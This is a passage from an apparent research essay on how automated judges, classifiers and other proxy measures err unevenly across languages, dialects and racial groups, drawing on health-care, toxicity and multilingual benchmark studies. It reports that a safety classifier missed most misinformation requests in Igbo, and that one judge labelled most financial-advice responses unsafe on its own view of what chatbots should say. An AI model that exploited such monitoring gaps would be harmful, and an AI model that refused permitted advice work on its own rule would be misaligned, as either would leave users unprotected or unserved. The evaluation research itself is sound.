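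Equal error rates shrink a gap but don't hide or reverse it as long as J is well above zero. The scores themselves can still be wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge makes weak systems look better than they are and strong ones look worse. Epidemiologists have long distinguished between equal and unequal error rates. They call errors that are equally likely in the groups being compared non-differential misclassification. Such errors usually make a difference look smaller than it is, according to the *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* from EFSA, the European Union's food safety agency. When the error rates differ between the groups, the misclassification is differential. Group-dependent proxy error is of this kind, and it can shrink, erase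 or reverse a gap, or create one where none exists.

The example is extreme because the judge's sensitivity had to fall from 90% to 20% to hide a failure rate of 20% completely. If it had fallen only to 60%, the judge would have flagged 14.4% of the conversations in B, and the developer would have seen a gap of 8 percentage points instead of the true 15. Lower failure rates are easier to hide. If the chatbot failed in 8% of the conversations in B and the false alarm rate stayed at 2%, the two languages would look alike at a sensitivity of 57%.

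### Which checks would catch it

Whether the system really does worse in a subgroup and whether the proxy's scores are worse there are separate matters, which gives four combinations.

| System in the subgroup | Proxy's scores in the subgroup | What a breakdown of the proxy's scores shows | Check that settles the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does worse | Worse | A real gap, perhaps of the wrong size | The breakdown finds it; ground truth from the subgroup gives its size |
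| Does worse | No worse | No gap | Ground truth from the subgroup |
| Does no worse | Worse | A gap that doesn't exist | Ground truth from the subgroup |
| Does no worse | No worse | No gap | Ground truth from the subgroup |

Language B belongs in the row where the system does worse but the scores don't show it. A developer looking only at the judge's scores couldn't tell this apart from the good case in the last row. An overall score can't distinguish any of the four rows, and overall validation can do so only if someone splits the validation sample by subgroup and the sample contains enough examples.

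Finding a gap that doesn't exist also does damage, since a team may spend months fixing a system that works. In criminal justice, arrest records are a well-known source of both kinds of mistake. Courts use risk assessment tools to estimate who will commit another offence, but researchers usually have to test the tools against these records. If police are more likely to arrest offenders of one race than of another, the tools' apparent errors will differ by race for reasons that have nothing to do with offending. In *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020) tested how much this could matter in two real datasets and found that even small biases in the arrest records could call a fairness study's conclusions into question.

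### The argument, premise by premise

The reasons for expecting undetected failures come down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Evaluators seldom check proxies against ground truth.
2. When they do, they mostly check all cases together.
3. Proxy error differs between subgroups.
4. So some systems fail in a subgroup without their evaluators noticing.

Saying that evaluators "seldom" validate their proxies is too strong for some fields. It fits research on model confidence better than it fits hospitals, most of which say they test at least some of their models. The argument barely depends on how often evaluators check, though. If every evaluator validated every proxy and reported the overall agreement, they would catch judges that are bad everywhere, but the judge in the example would still pass with 96%.

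The premise about overall checks therefore matters more, and it is fairly well supported, since only 14% of radiology validation studies and one in 49 healthcare studies with an automated judge reported results by subgroup. Evaluators sometimes have too few labelled responses to do so. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), a person labelled 200 responses to validate the judge, but most categories of the safety benchmark had too few of these for a separate estimate.

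The clearest signs that proxy error differs between groups come from multilingual work. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a benchmark of riddles from many cultures, kappa between judges and people was around 0.8 overall but ranged from 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) reports agreement above 85% in most languages but noticeably lower agreement in Igbo. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), the judge's labels differed from people's by more than 5% in six of ten languages. Some of this variation may come from the human scoring. The people who scored the riddles agreed perfectly with each other in Luganda but had a kappa of only 0.59 in Ukrainian, so some answers may be harder to mark.

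The conclusion does not follow from the three premises alone, because a proxy that is less accurate in one subgroup might score answers there too low and exaggerate a failure. A failure stays hidden only if the proxy scores answers too high in the same subgroup where the system does badly. This would sometimes happen even if the two were unrelated, which is enough for a conclusion about "some systems". It is likely to happen more often than that, because today the system and the judge are usually both language models trained on similar text. A model that has seen little Igbo is likely to be poor both at answering in Igbo and at detecting a bad answer. The grammar-test filter that Tang and Qu studied shared weaknesses of this kind with the models being tested.

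The conclusion does not establish how many such failures there are or how serious they are. User complaints will also reveal some of them, even if no evaluation does.

### Does a proxy only need to rank systems?

Many evaluators would reply that they don't need correct scores. They want to know which of several systems is best, or whether this week's version beats last week's, and a judge whose scores are all off by the same amount will still rank them correctly. This was the original defence of BLEU, and there is good evidence for a similar claim. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports that accuracy figures don't carry over from one image dataset to another, but rankings do. Researchers built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When they trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, the models ranked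 in the same order as on ImageNet.

Automated judges can be similarly consistent in how they rank results. In *K-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on real scientific requests, three judges ranked 1,602 runs in nearly the same order (a concordance of 0.955, where 1 means identical rankings), although their average scores differed by a full point. This agreement doesn't show that experts would rank the runs the same way.

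The defence holds if a judge's sensitivity and false alarm rate are the same for every system, because each true difference is then multiplied by the same J and the ranking stays the same. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) reaches the same result for scores with two levels, such as pass and fail, but finds that with three or more levels even a consistent judge can leave the ranking undetermined.

So the defence works only if the judge makes the same errors on every system, and often it doesn't. In the ImageNet tests, a computer compared each answer with a fixed label, so a wrong label was wrong for every model. But an automated judge reads what each system wrote, and some systems' mistakes are harder to spot than others'.

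Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this with two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on a benchmark whose correct answers are known. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate on the biology questions, but two judges reported that it was 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate, with margins of error that clearly excluded a tie. Both judges were much worse at telling right answers from wrong ones for Gemma than for Qwen. One judge's J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09, close to guessing, for Gemma. Biology was a particularly bad case, but even in mathematics, where the judges were better and the two models were almost level, both judges gave Qwen a clear lead of about 4 points.

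Machine translation has the same problem. *A Measure of the System Dependence of Automated Metrics* (von Däniken, Deriu and Cieliebak, 2024) examines XCOMET, the automatic metric that had agreed best with people in a 2023 competition, using 15 systems that translate Chinese into English. An XCOMET score of 0.7 corresponded to an average human rating of −5.2 for the best system's translations and −10.2 for the worst system's, where zero is flawless. XCOMET ranked the worst system 12th instead of 15th and swapped the top two.

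A ranking of 15 systems can look good overall even if a few are misplaced. Buyers are usually choosing among the best systems, but *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that a high correlation between rankings is easy to get when systems vary widely in quality, and that it reveals little about whether a judge can tell the best ones apart.

Han and Kim (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*. Users had already voted on 4,000 contests between nine chatbots. Han and Kim had five judges decide the same contests, then compared each judge's ranking with the users'. They had preregistered a prediction that the typical rank correlation would be above 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, but the median was 0.67. The two best judges reached 0.89, each reversing 2 of the 36 pairs of chatbots, while the worst reached 0.17 and reversed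 15. The users' votes record what people liked, which isn't always what was correct, so these numbers measure disagreement with users more than outright error.

Subgroups cause a further difficulty, which arises even if the judge treats every system identically. Go back to the 10,000 conversations and suppose the developers update the chatbot. Failures in language B fall from 200 to 100, and failures in language A rise from 450 to 500. The update is an improvement, with 600 failures in place of 650. Now let the judge keep exactly the same error rates in each language as before:

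| | Old version | Updated version |
|---|---|---|
| True failures in A | 450 | 500 |
| True failures in B | 200 | 100 |
| **True failures, total** | **650** | **600** |
| Conversations flagged in A | 576 | 620 |
| Conversations flagged in B | 64 | 47 |
| **Conversations flagged, total** | **640** | **667** |

The judge ranks the update below the old version because each extra failure in A adds 0.88 flags on average, while each failure fixed in B removes only 0.17. A team that trusted the judge would reject the update. If the team kept choosing versions by this score, it would tend to give up good answers in language B for slightly better ones in A, and the score would rise each time.

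The ranking defence holds for some comparisons. Evaluators can rely on the order if the judge's errors are about the same for every system and every group, or if the systems differ by far more than the errors do. But they need some ground truth to know whether either condition is met. Many decisions also don't involve a ranking. A company deciding whether to offer its chatbot to speakers of language B has to know that the chatbot fails in a fifth of their conversations, even if every rival does worse.

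### Do the errors average out?

Checking more conversations would not fix the judge's errors in the example, because they are systematic, and only random errors average out. With ten times as many conversations, the judge would still flag 6.4% in each language, and the developer would be more confident that there was no gap.

The judge's errors in the example nearly cancel out in the total. It misses 205 failures and raises 195 false alarms, so its count is only 10 too low. But it overstates the number of failures in language A by 126 and understates the number in language B by 136, so the accurate total doesn't show how well the judge works for people who speak only one of the languages.

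Adding more judges helps less than one might hope, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found that in up to 28% of their comparisons, one system appeared significantly better than another when they treated the judges as independent, but not when they accounted for these shared errors.

Han and Kim's results support the same conclusion. Three inexpensive judges from different companies all disagreed with the user on 15.8% of the contests where each of them picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their disagreements were unrelated. Users' mistakes probably explain part of this, because when a user votes for the worse answer, every good judge will disagree with that vote. When Han and Kim averaged the votes for each pair of chatbots, the three judges shared only one wrong conclusion in 23.

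They also checked whether a judge gets closer to the users' verdict as it decides more contests. For the two judges that agreed most with users, 25 contests were enough to settle 22 of the 23 pairs. The judge that agreed least still hadn't settled on the users' choice for 16 of the 23 pairs at the largest sample sizes they tried, up to 100 contests per pair.

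## Failures that direct measurement revealed

The chatbot that failed in a fifth of its conversations in language B is hypothetical, but real proxies have failed for particular groups in similar ways. The best-documented case comes from American health care. Others involve programs that score text for toxicity and language models that grade answers in dozens of languages. The errors vary widely in size and direction, and researchers found them only by getting ground truth for the affected group.

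### Health spending and health need

The health-care algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied gives every patient a risk score, and patients with high scores can get extra nursing and appointments. The hospital that supplied the data automatically put patients forward for this extra care if they scored above the 97th percentile, and prompted doctors to consider it for patients who scored above the 55th. The records covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015.

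The algorithm looked fair when judged by spending, and it didn't use race as an input. At the median score, annual spending averaged $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059, so both gaps were only 3–4%.

The researchers then counted each patient's active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 on average, about 26% more than the 3.8 for White patients. Laboratory results also showed that Black patients tended to have worse blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney function than White patients with the same score.

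The two results are consistent because Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Less of the spending on Black patients went to surgery and specialists, and more went to emergency visits and dialysis. An algorithm that predicted spending perfectly would have reproduced this gap, so a better model or more data would not have removed it.

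Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection to estimate how many people this affected. They replaced the healthiest White patient above the threshold with the sickest Black patient below it, and repeated the swap until the Black and White patients at the threshold were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those selected automatically rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

A real algorithm would fall short of the simulation's result, because the simulation used each patient's actual illnesses and an algorithm has to predict them. The researchers also trained their own algorithms on the same records. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the algorithm predicted total spending, and 26.7% when it predicted chronic conditions.

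The count of chronic conditions is an imperfect measure too. A condition appears in the records only if a doctor has diagnosed it, so people who see doctors less often look healthier than they are. If this affected Black patients more, the true gap would be larger than the one reported. The laboratory results have a similar weakness because they exist only for patients whose doctors ordered the tests.

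The data came from a single hospital, but the manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million insured patients nationwide and found the same pattern. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the algorithm to predict a mixture of health and spending, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The correction was fairly easy because the insurance records already contained the diagnoses.

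New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to the manufacturer's parent company within days of publication. Obermeyer and several colleagues later wrote the *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (2021), a guide for other organisations. Under its method, an organisation writes down what each algorithm should predict and what it actually predicts, then compares the two in each group.

Some of the same researchers found a similar problem in a measure designed by doctors. *An algorithmic approach to reducing unexplained pain disparities in underserved populations* (Pierson, Cutler and colleagues, 2021) examined the standard scale that radiologists use to grade knee arthritis on X-rays. Black patients report more pain than White patients with the same grade. The grades accounted for only 9% of the racial difference in pain, while an algorithm trained to predict patients' own pain reports from the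 same X-rays accounted for 43%. The X-rays evidently contained signs of painful damage that the scale leaves out. Pain reports are subjective, but they are close to the target here because pain is a main reason for replacing a knee.

### Toxicity classifiers and dialect

A toxicity classifier is a program that estimates how likely people are to find a piece of text rude or hateful. Websites use these classifiers to moderate comments. Researchers also use them to score language models by having a model write thousands of passages and reporting how many the classifier flags.

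Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, trained classifiers on two widely used collections of labelled tweets. They then looked at tweets that human annotators had marked as inoffensive. On one collection, the classifier wrongly called 46% of these tweets offensive when they were in African American English, and 9% when they were in the English more typical of White users. (Another program had inferred the dialect, so some tweets may be in the wrong group.)

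The classifier's overall accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets, 94% against 88%. Most of those tweets were labelled "offensive", so a classifier that leaned towards calling them offensive usually matched the labels. Anyone who compared only accuracy between the dialects would have concluded that the classifier worked better for African American English.

The labels were part of the problem. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them which dialect it was probably written in. The classifiers were trained on labels from annotators who had not been given this information.

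*Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) examined what happens when developers use a classifier's toxicity score as a goal. The researchers applied several methods of making a language model less toxic, such as removing flagged text from its training data, and had people rate the output. The methods greatly improved the automatic scores, but after the strongest interventions, people often disagreed with the classifier about passages it still scored as highly toxic.

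A classifier that was good enough to show that a model had a serious toxicity problem may be useless for measuring what remains of it, because more of its flags are wrong when toxic passages are rarer. For example, if a classifier catches 90% of toxic passages and wrongly flags 2% of the rest, as the judge does in language A, about 70% of its flags are correct when 5% of passages are toxic. If developers reduce the toxic share to 0.5%, only about 18% of its flags are correct.

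Detoxification also made the models worse at modelling text about marginalised groups and text in their dialects, because the classifier had penalised such text. Training on a proxy's scores can therefore build the proxy's errors into the system.

Developers often train chatbots with *reward models*, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. *Rejected Dialects* (2025), by Mire, Aysola and colleagues, tested reward models on matched texts in African American English and mainstream American English. The models' scores matched human preferences about 4 percentage points less often on the African American English versions. The models also often scored the African American English version of a text lower, and tended to score mainstream English replies higher even when the user wrote in African American English. The loss of accuracy is modest, and the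 measurement assumes that rewriting answers in another dialect doesn't change which one is better. The preference for mainstream English is more worrying, since a chatbot trained on these scores would learn to avoid the dialect.

Dialect isn't always the largest source of error. Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2025), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, had three language models rate toxicity in 60 language varieties. The models' ratings were inconsistent across dialects, but their agreement with people's ratings was even weaker.

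Safety classifiers can also miss harmful requests in particular languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* collected false claims from fact-checkers in eight regions, turned them into requests for articles, and translated the requests into eight languages. Nearly every request asked for misinformation (in a check of 50, two could be read as true), so the share that a classifier flagged was roughly its sensitivity, and humans didn't have to label every case. Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, flagged 32–50% of the requests in seven languages but only 9% in Igbo. Its categories of harm don't cover every false claim, which helps explain the low rates in the other seven languages but not the gap between them and Igbo, since the requests were much the same in every language. Igbo was an exception among the languages with less training data. The classifier flagged 42% of requests in Nepali,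 about the same as in English, and did best in Urdu.

### A consistent judge can be consistently wrong

Much of the evidence about automated judges in other languages measures how consistent a judge's verdicts are. In *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Fu and Liu (2025) gave models the same content in different languages and compared each model's verdicts across languages. Agreement, measured by kappa, averaged about 0.3. The highest value for yes-or-no verdicts was 0.54, from GPT-4o on a summarisation dataset, and the highest for graded scores was 0.32. A model trained on multilingual data was not clearly more consistent.

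A low value is evidence of errors even without human labels. If a judge passes an answer in English and fails a faithful translation of it, one of the verdicts must be wrong. So if a judge changes its yes-or-no verdict on 20% of answers, its error rates in the two languages add up to at least 20%. But this calculation can't show which language has more errors, and a bad translation can change the verdict without the judge making an error.

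High consistency shows much less, because a judge can repeat the same mistake in every language. *When Languages Disagree* (2026) reports both consistency and accuracy for a judge on tasks with known answers. The judge was more consistent across languages on MMLU-ProX, a set of exam questions, than on XStoryCloze, which tests whether a model can pick the right ending for a story (kappa of 0.55 versus 0.24), but it was less accurate (56% versus 74%). The tasks differ, so the comparison isn't exact, but the same pattern appeared within MMLU-ProX, where a modified version of the judge had higher accuracy (58%) and lower kappa (0.50) than the original.

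In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six models judge the safety of responses in English, French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi. Some responses concerned violence and other obvious harms, while others gave advice in regulated fields such as finance. GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the responses, gave every advice response the same safety verdict in all six languages. Claude Haiku 4.5 was less consistent, but it called most of the advice responses unsafe because it held that a chatbot shouldn't give such advice. The study used no human labels, so it can't show which judge was more accurate.

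The judges were generally more reliable on obvious harms. For example, the chance-corrected agreement between Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety verdicts in different languages was 0.80 for violence and 0.46 for advice. The type of content can therefore affect reliability as much as the language does. A developer who validated a safety judge on violent requests would learn little about how it treats financial advice.

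### When native speakers check the judge

Direct comparisons with people are rarer, and their results are more mixed. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, native speakers recorded whether chatbots agreed or refused to write the false articles. People find this distinction easy, and two annotators agreed on 97% of an initial sample. Two judges matched the human labels about 90% of the time overall but did worse in Igbo.

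The researchers considered the overall figure good enough to use one of these judges, Llama 3.3 70B, on 669,280 more responses, which the same model had written. An eighth of them were in Igbo, so the comparison between languages depends on a judge that the researchers knew was weaker in Igbo. The Igbo refusal rates could be too low or too high, depending on whether the judge more often missed refusals or labeled other responses as refusals. This problem affects the researchers' main findings about countries less, because those compare responses within the same language.

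*CulturalRiddles* has the largest number of direct measurements, since native speakers scored 68,067 distinct answers to its riddles. Overall, two judges agreed with these speakers about as well as the speakers agreed with each other, but agreement was lowest in Swahili and highest in Belarusian and Catalan.

The low kappa for Swahili may come partly from a lopsided sample, because Swahili was one of the eight hardest communities, where models answered only 4–14% of riddles correctly on average. But that can't fully explain the low agreement, since the human scorers agreed perfectly in Luganda, which was just as hard. The number of speakers doesn't explain the differences either, since Swahili has many more speakers than Belarusian or Catalan.

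Some of the judges' errors depended more on the kind of answer than on the language. They rejected 25–29% of valid answers that differed from the one in the answer key, but only about 5% of those that people had simply marked correct. A judge without local knowledge can do little more than compare an answer with the key. The judges also accepted too many wrong answers from the strongest models. Both accepted 9% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that native speakers had rejected, perhaps because a strong model's wrong answers are more plausible.

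For these riddles, a language-model judge is a large improvement on the older method of matching each answer exactly against the key, even though the judge's accuracy is uneven. Exact matching missed about 47% of the responses that people or the judges eventually counted as correct. It also changed the order of the models. Claude Opus 4.7 rose from fifth to third once the researchers counted the other valid answers.

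Judges have more trouble finding cultural mistakes in a long text without an answer key. For *JuICE* (2026), 44 native speakers from the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh marked errors in 1,050 responses, such as stories and advice. In one story set in Bangladesh, a character went to a coffee shop instead of the roadside tea stall a local reader would expect. No judge caught more than 48% of the errors the speakers had marked.

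The judges did best on plain factual and language errors and worst on missing cultural context, where six of the strongest found only 19–31% of the errors in the full dataset. When classifying single sentences, most were right 78–85% of the time, mainly because most sentences contained no error. Claude Opus 4.7 was right on 85% of sentences but caught only 24% of the faulty ones.

These numbers may slightly understate the judges' ability. A judge had to mark roughly the same words as the annotators to get credit, and a second native speaker working alone would also have missed some errors. *JuICE* also warns against using its scores to rank how well judges understand each country, because the kinds of error differed from country to country. The Bengali responses from Bangladesh had many outright language mistakes, which are easier to find, so a judge could score well on them and still miss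 subtler problems.

### Steady correlation, shifting scores

*M-GATE* seems to contradict the reports of weak judges in low-resource languages. It tests translation by having a model translate an English sentence into another language and back. Three judges compare the two English sentences and score from 1 to 5 how much of the meaning survived. To validate the judges, three professional linguists scored 300 of these pairs, 100 each for languages with large, moderate and very small amounts of training data.

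| Training data for the language | Correlation between judges and people | Judges' average score minus people's |
|---|---|---|
| A lot | 0.80 | −0.29 |
| A moderate amount | 0.77 | −0.35 |
| Very little | 0.78 | 0.00 |

The correlation is almost the same in all three groups, which suggests the judges can tell good translations from bad ones. But the study's design probably explains much of the similarity. The judges read only the English back-translations, so the result doesn't show that they would be reliable reading Tigrinya or Dzongkha. The human raters also saw only the English, so neither they nor the judges could spot a poor translation that happened to translate back into the right sentence.

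The last column shows a problem that correlation doesn't measure, since a judge could take 0.3 points off every score without changing its correlation with people. Here the judges were about 0.3 points harsher than people in the two groups with more training data, but matched people's scores on average in the group with very little. If people would give a 4 to both a translation through German and one through Tigrinya, the judges would give them about 3.7 and 4.0, and the Tigrinya translation would appear to be better.

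*M-GATE* treats the judges' harshness as a constant that leaves the ranking of models unchanged. That is reasonable when models are tested on the same languages, but it doesn't apply to comparisons between languages, which the benchmark also offers. The shift in scores makes the gap between well-resourced and poorly resourced languages look smaller than it is.

The judges' extra harshness comes to about 0.07 on the benchmark's scale from 0 to 1, much less than the gap between German (0.88) and Fijian (0.29). The finding that models lose far more meaning in Fijian therefore holds, but a difference of 0.05 between two languages from different groups could be due to the judges. The size of this shift is also uncertain. With 100 pairs per group and typical disagreements of about 0.7 points, a difference of 0.3 points is roughly two and a half standard errors, so chance is an unlikely but possible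 explanation. The sample also contained equal numbers of low-scoring and high-scoring pairs, and the shift might differ in ordinary use, where most scores are high.

The gap between agreement on order and agreement on scores can be even wider. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (Alali, Ocampo and Ceolin, 2026) compared 12 freely downloadable models with experts who had rated replies to hateful messages. Two of the models put the replies in a roughly sensible order but used the scale differently from the experts. For coherence, Qwen 2.5 72B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 with the experts' but a kappa of only 0.17, even though this version of kappa gives partial credit for near misses. For aggressiveness, Mixtral 8×22B's scores had a rank correlation of 0.43 and a kappa of 0.07.

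Comparing replies to the same message removes some of that difference. When Alali and colleagues used Qwen's scores only to pick the more coherent of two replies, its kappa with the experts was 0.35, compared with 0.25 when they asked it to compare the replies directly. But on whether a reply was fit to use without editing, no model's scores agreed with the experts' more than random scoring might have, so the scores gave no useful ranking. These models are several generations old, and newer ones may do better.

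The hateful messages targeted 15 groups, and the main results pool them. Six groups had more than 100 replies each, from 118 for Jews to 463 for Muslims, which is enough for a rough separate check. The other nine, including refugees and people with disabilities, had fewer than 25 each. If a judge made frequent errors on replies defending disabled people, the pooled figure would hardly change.

### Seven languages without human labels

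*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau et al., 2026) measured how often 24 models refuse requests for help with gaining power or taking it from others. It used the same 768 questions in eight languages, and one automated judge decided whether each response was a refusal. On 60 English responses, the judge agreed with the majority of human annotators 88% of the time (kappa 0.77). The judge did well by the standard of the annotators' agreement with one another (kappa 0.62). With only 60 cases, however, its true agreement with the majority could be anywhere from about 78% to 94%.

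The judge also scored about 129,000 responses in Spanish, German, French, Hindi, Swahili, Chinese and Portuguese, for which there were no human labels. Martorell and colleagues compared it with a judge from another company on responses from five models, and found a kappa of 0.77–0.80 in every language. This agreement makes it less likely that one judge alone was unreliable in Swahili, for example, but both judges could have made the same mistakes. Martorell and colleagues acknowledge that they validated the judge against human labels only in English.

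Their main result about language is that individual models refuse more in some languages than in others, but these differences largely cancel out across models. Average refusal rates in the eight languages were within 5 percentage points of each other for every type of request. A judge that is less accurate in some languages could easily create or hide a difference this small. There is no evidence that this judge had that problem, but the judges in *To Lie or Not to Lie?* were worse at deciding whether a model refused in Igbo, so good results in English don't rule it out. A few dozen human labels in each language would at least reveal a large drop in accuracy.

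### How general is the pattern?

Researchers have found group-dependent proxy errors in medicine, content moderation and multilingual evaluation, and related failures in face recognition, tax audits and unlabelled subtypes of disease. The problem therefore isn't limited to one field. But these cases are weak evidence of how often proxies fail this way, because nobody chose them at random. Researchers tend to look where they already suspect a problem, and a paper that finds one is easier to publish.

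Several checks found little or no gap. The correlation in *M-GATE* was steady across all three groups of languages. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?*, the judges did well in most languages, including several that developers often neglect. The judge in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* stayed within 5% of people's labels in four of ten languages. Some of these checks were too small or too coarse to find a moderate gap, since a group such as "languages with very little training data" can contain one language where the judge fails.

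Performance in low-resource languages seems to depend on the task and the judge as well as on the language. Doğruöz and colleagues describe a study in which judges agreed very poorly with people in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi, and results for Igbo also suggest poor agreement. But Llama Guard 3 did better in Urdu than in English. A good result for one judge is therefore weak evidence about another.

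The direction of the error also varies. Using spending as the measure hid a serious failure, while toxicity classifiers flagged offence in African American English where people saw none. The judges in *M-GATE* made a real gap look slightly smaller. For Igbo and Swahili, the published agreement figures don't show whether the judges were too lenient or too strict, so nobody can tell from them whether the systems do worse in those languages than their scores suggest.

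## When the ground truth is itself wrong

Researchers found the failures in health care, moderation and multilingual evaluation because they trusted one measurement over another, such as diagnoses over spending or native speakers over an automated judge. That trust was mostly reasonable, but calling a measurement ground truth doesn't make it correct. *LiveMedBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, calculated how well two physicians agreed by labelling one "Ground Truth" and the other "Predictor", but swapping the labels would not have changed the result.

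A measurement counts as ground truth if it is closer to the target than the proxy under test. In *Evaluation Validity in Information Retrieval*, a paper on search engines, Thomas, Craswell and colleagues (2026) call assessments "gold" only if they come from people who know the subject and had the question themselves. Assessments made on a searcher's behalf are "silver" if the assessor knows the subject and "bronze" if not. Whose assessment is closest depends on the target. A patient is the best judge of whether an answer was easy to follow, but usually a poor judge of whether the dose was right.

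### Experts who disagree

Physicians graded chatbot answers for HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, by deciding whether each answer met set criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 of these decisions and found that the physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

Automated judges seem to agree with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other, based on two comparisons that Li and colleagues cite. On HealthBench, macro-F1 ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 between models and physicians, and from 0.57 to 0.73 between physicians. (Macro-F1 averages how well two raters agree on "met" and on "not met", and 1 is perfect.) On MedHELM, a collection of medical benchmarks, a jury of three models had a correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, compared with 0.43 between clinicians.

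The MedHELM result is weaker than it looks. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) based it on 56 outputs, and the 95% confidence interval for the jury runs from 0.10 to 0.69. The jury did better than the clinicians on one of the two benchmarks (0.63 against 0.52) and worse on the other (0.31 against 0.46). BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar a text is to a reference answer, also scored higher than the clinicians, at 0.44, but few people would take that as grounds for replacing a doctor with a text-similarity score.

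Suppose each case has a right answer, each physician finds it with probability a, and their mistakes are independent. Two physicians then disagree on a share 2a(1 − a) of cases, so a disagreement rate of 22.5% implies that a is about 0.87. A judge with the same accuracy and independent mistakes would agree with a physician as often as another physician does. Under these favourable assumptions, matching the agreement rate between physicians shows that the judge is about as accurate as one typical physician.

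On these assumptions, a judge can agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other, so agreement between experts isn't the ceiling people often call it. A perfect judge would agree with each physician 87% of the time, while two physicians agree 77.5% of the time. But the assumptions may be wrong. Physicians and a judge that all learned the same outdated guideline will agree with one another even though they are all mistaken.

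Average agreement can also hide differences in the kinds of errors made. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, eight clinicians sorted 30 patient descriptions into three risk classes. Their agreement with an adjudicated standard ranged from a kappa of 0.15 to 0.93. Five of eleven language models equalled or beat the clinicians' pooled kappa of 0.52, but several models placed patients two classes away from the right one, which no clinician did.

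The result can also depend on the criterion. In *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment*, a study of answers about eye problems, a judge agreed with a senior ophthalmologist more than a junior doctor did on accuracy (kappa 0.79 versus 0.66) but less on completeness (0.44 versus 0.57). Judges don't always match experts overall either. On 52 HealthBench cases in *JHealthBench-L* (2026), judges scored about 0.67 against physicians, while physicians scored 0.73 against each other.

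*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) nevertheless uses a match as a pass mark. It accepted an automated grader if the grader's score was no lower than the bottom quartile of the physicians' scores, or if the confidence interval for the grader's score included the physicians' average. The second condition makes a mediocre grader more likely to pass when the validation sample is smaller, because a smaller sample gives a wider interval.

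The majority vote of several experts is a better standard than one expert's judgment, provided the experts don't tend to make the same mistakes. If seven physicians are each right 87% of the time and err independently, their majority is right more than 99% of the time. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025) used the majority vote of seven physicians to check whether summaries of patients' records contained the key facts. On one system's summaries, a jury of ten models reached a kappa of 0.81 with that majority, compared with 0.67 for a single physician. The intervals for the two kappas overlap, but agreement with a majority of seven is still better evidence that an AI judge is accurate than agreement with one physician.

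Evaluators can also remove some causes of disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians split on 28% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out relevant information, but on only 13% of cases with real medical uncertainty, the same as for cases with no uncertainty. Giving graders more context should therefore reduce disagreement, although the type of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest came from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

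Experts sometimes make mistakes that a language-model judge catches. *Artificial Authority*, a review of such judges in health care, describes a case in which human reviewers missed drugs wrongly included in an answer about asthma, and the judge noticed them. A disagreement between judge and expert is therefore a reason to recheck the case, since the expert's label may be wrong.

### More than one defensible answer

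Another physician's opinion can help only if the question has a right answer. Whether a comment is toxic may depend on how one reads the comment or the instructions, so a careful rater may find both "yes" and "no" reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when such raters must pick one.

Suppose 100 raters must each label a comment "toxic" or "not toxic". Forty think only "toxic" is reasonable, 30 think only "not toxic" is, and 30 would accept either. If the last 30 split evenly, 55 raters choose "toxic". If they all choose "not toxic" to be safe, only 40 raters choose "toxic", and the majority label flips although nobody's view has changed. An automated judge with the same views as the raters can look wrong because it breaks ties differently. Guerdan and colleagues prove that the raters' full views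 can't be recovered from such forced choices unless the instructions settle every tie.

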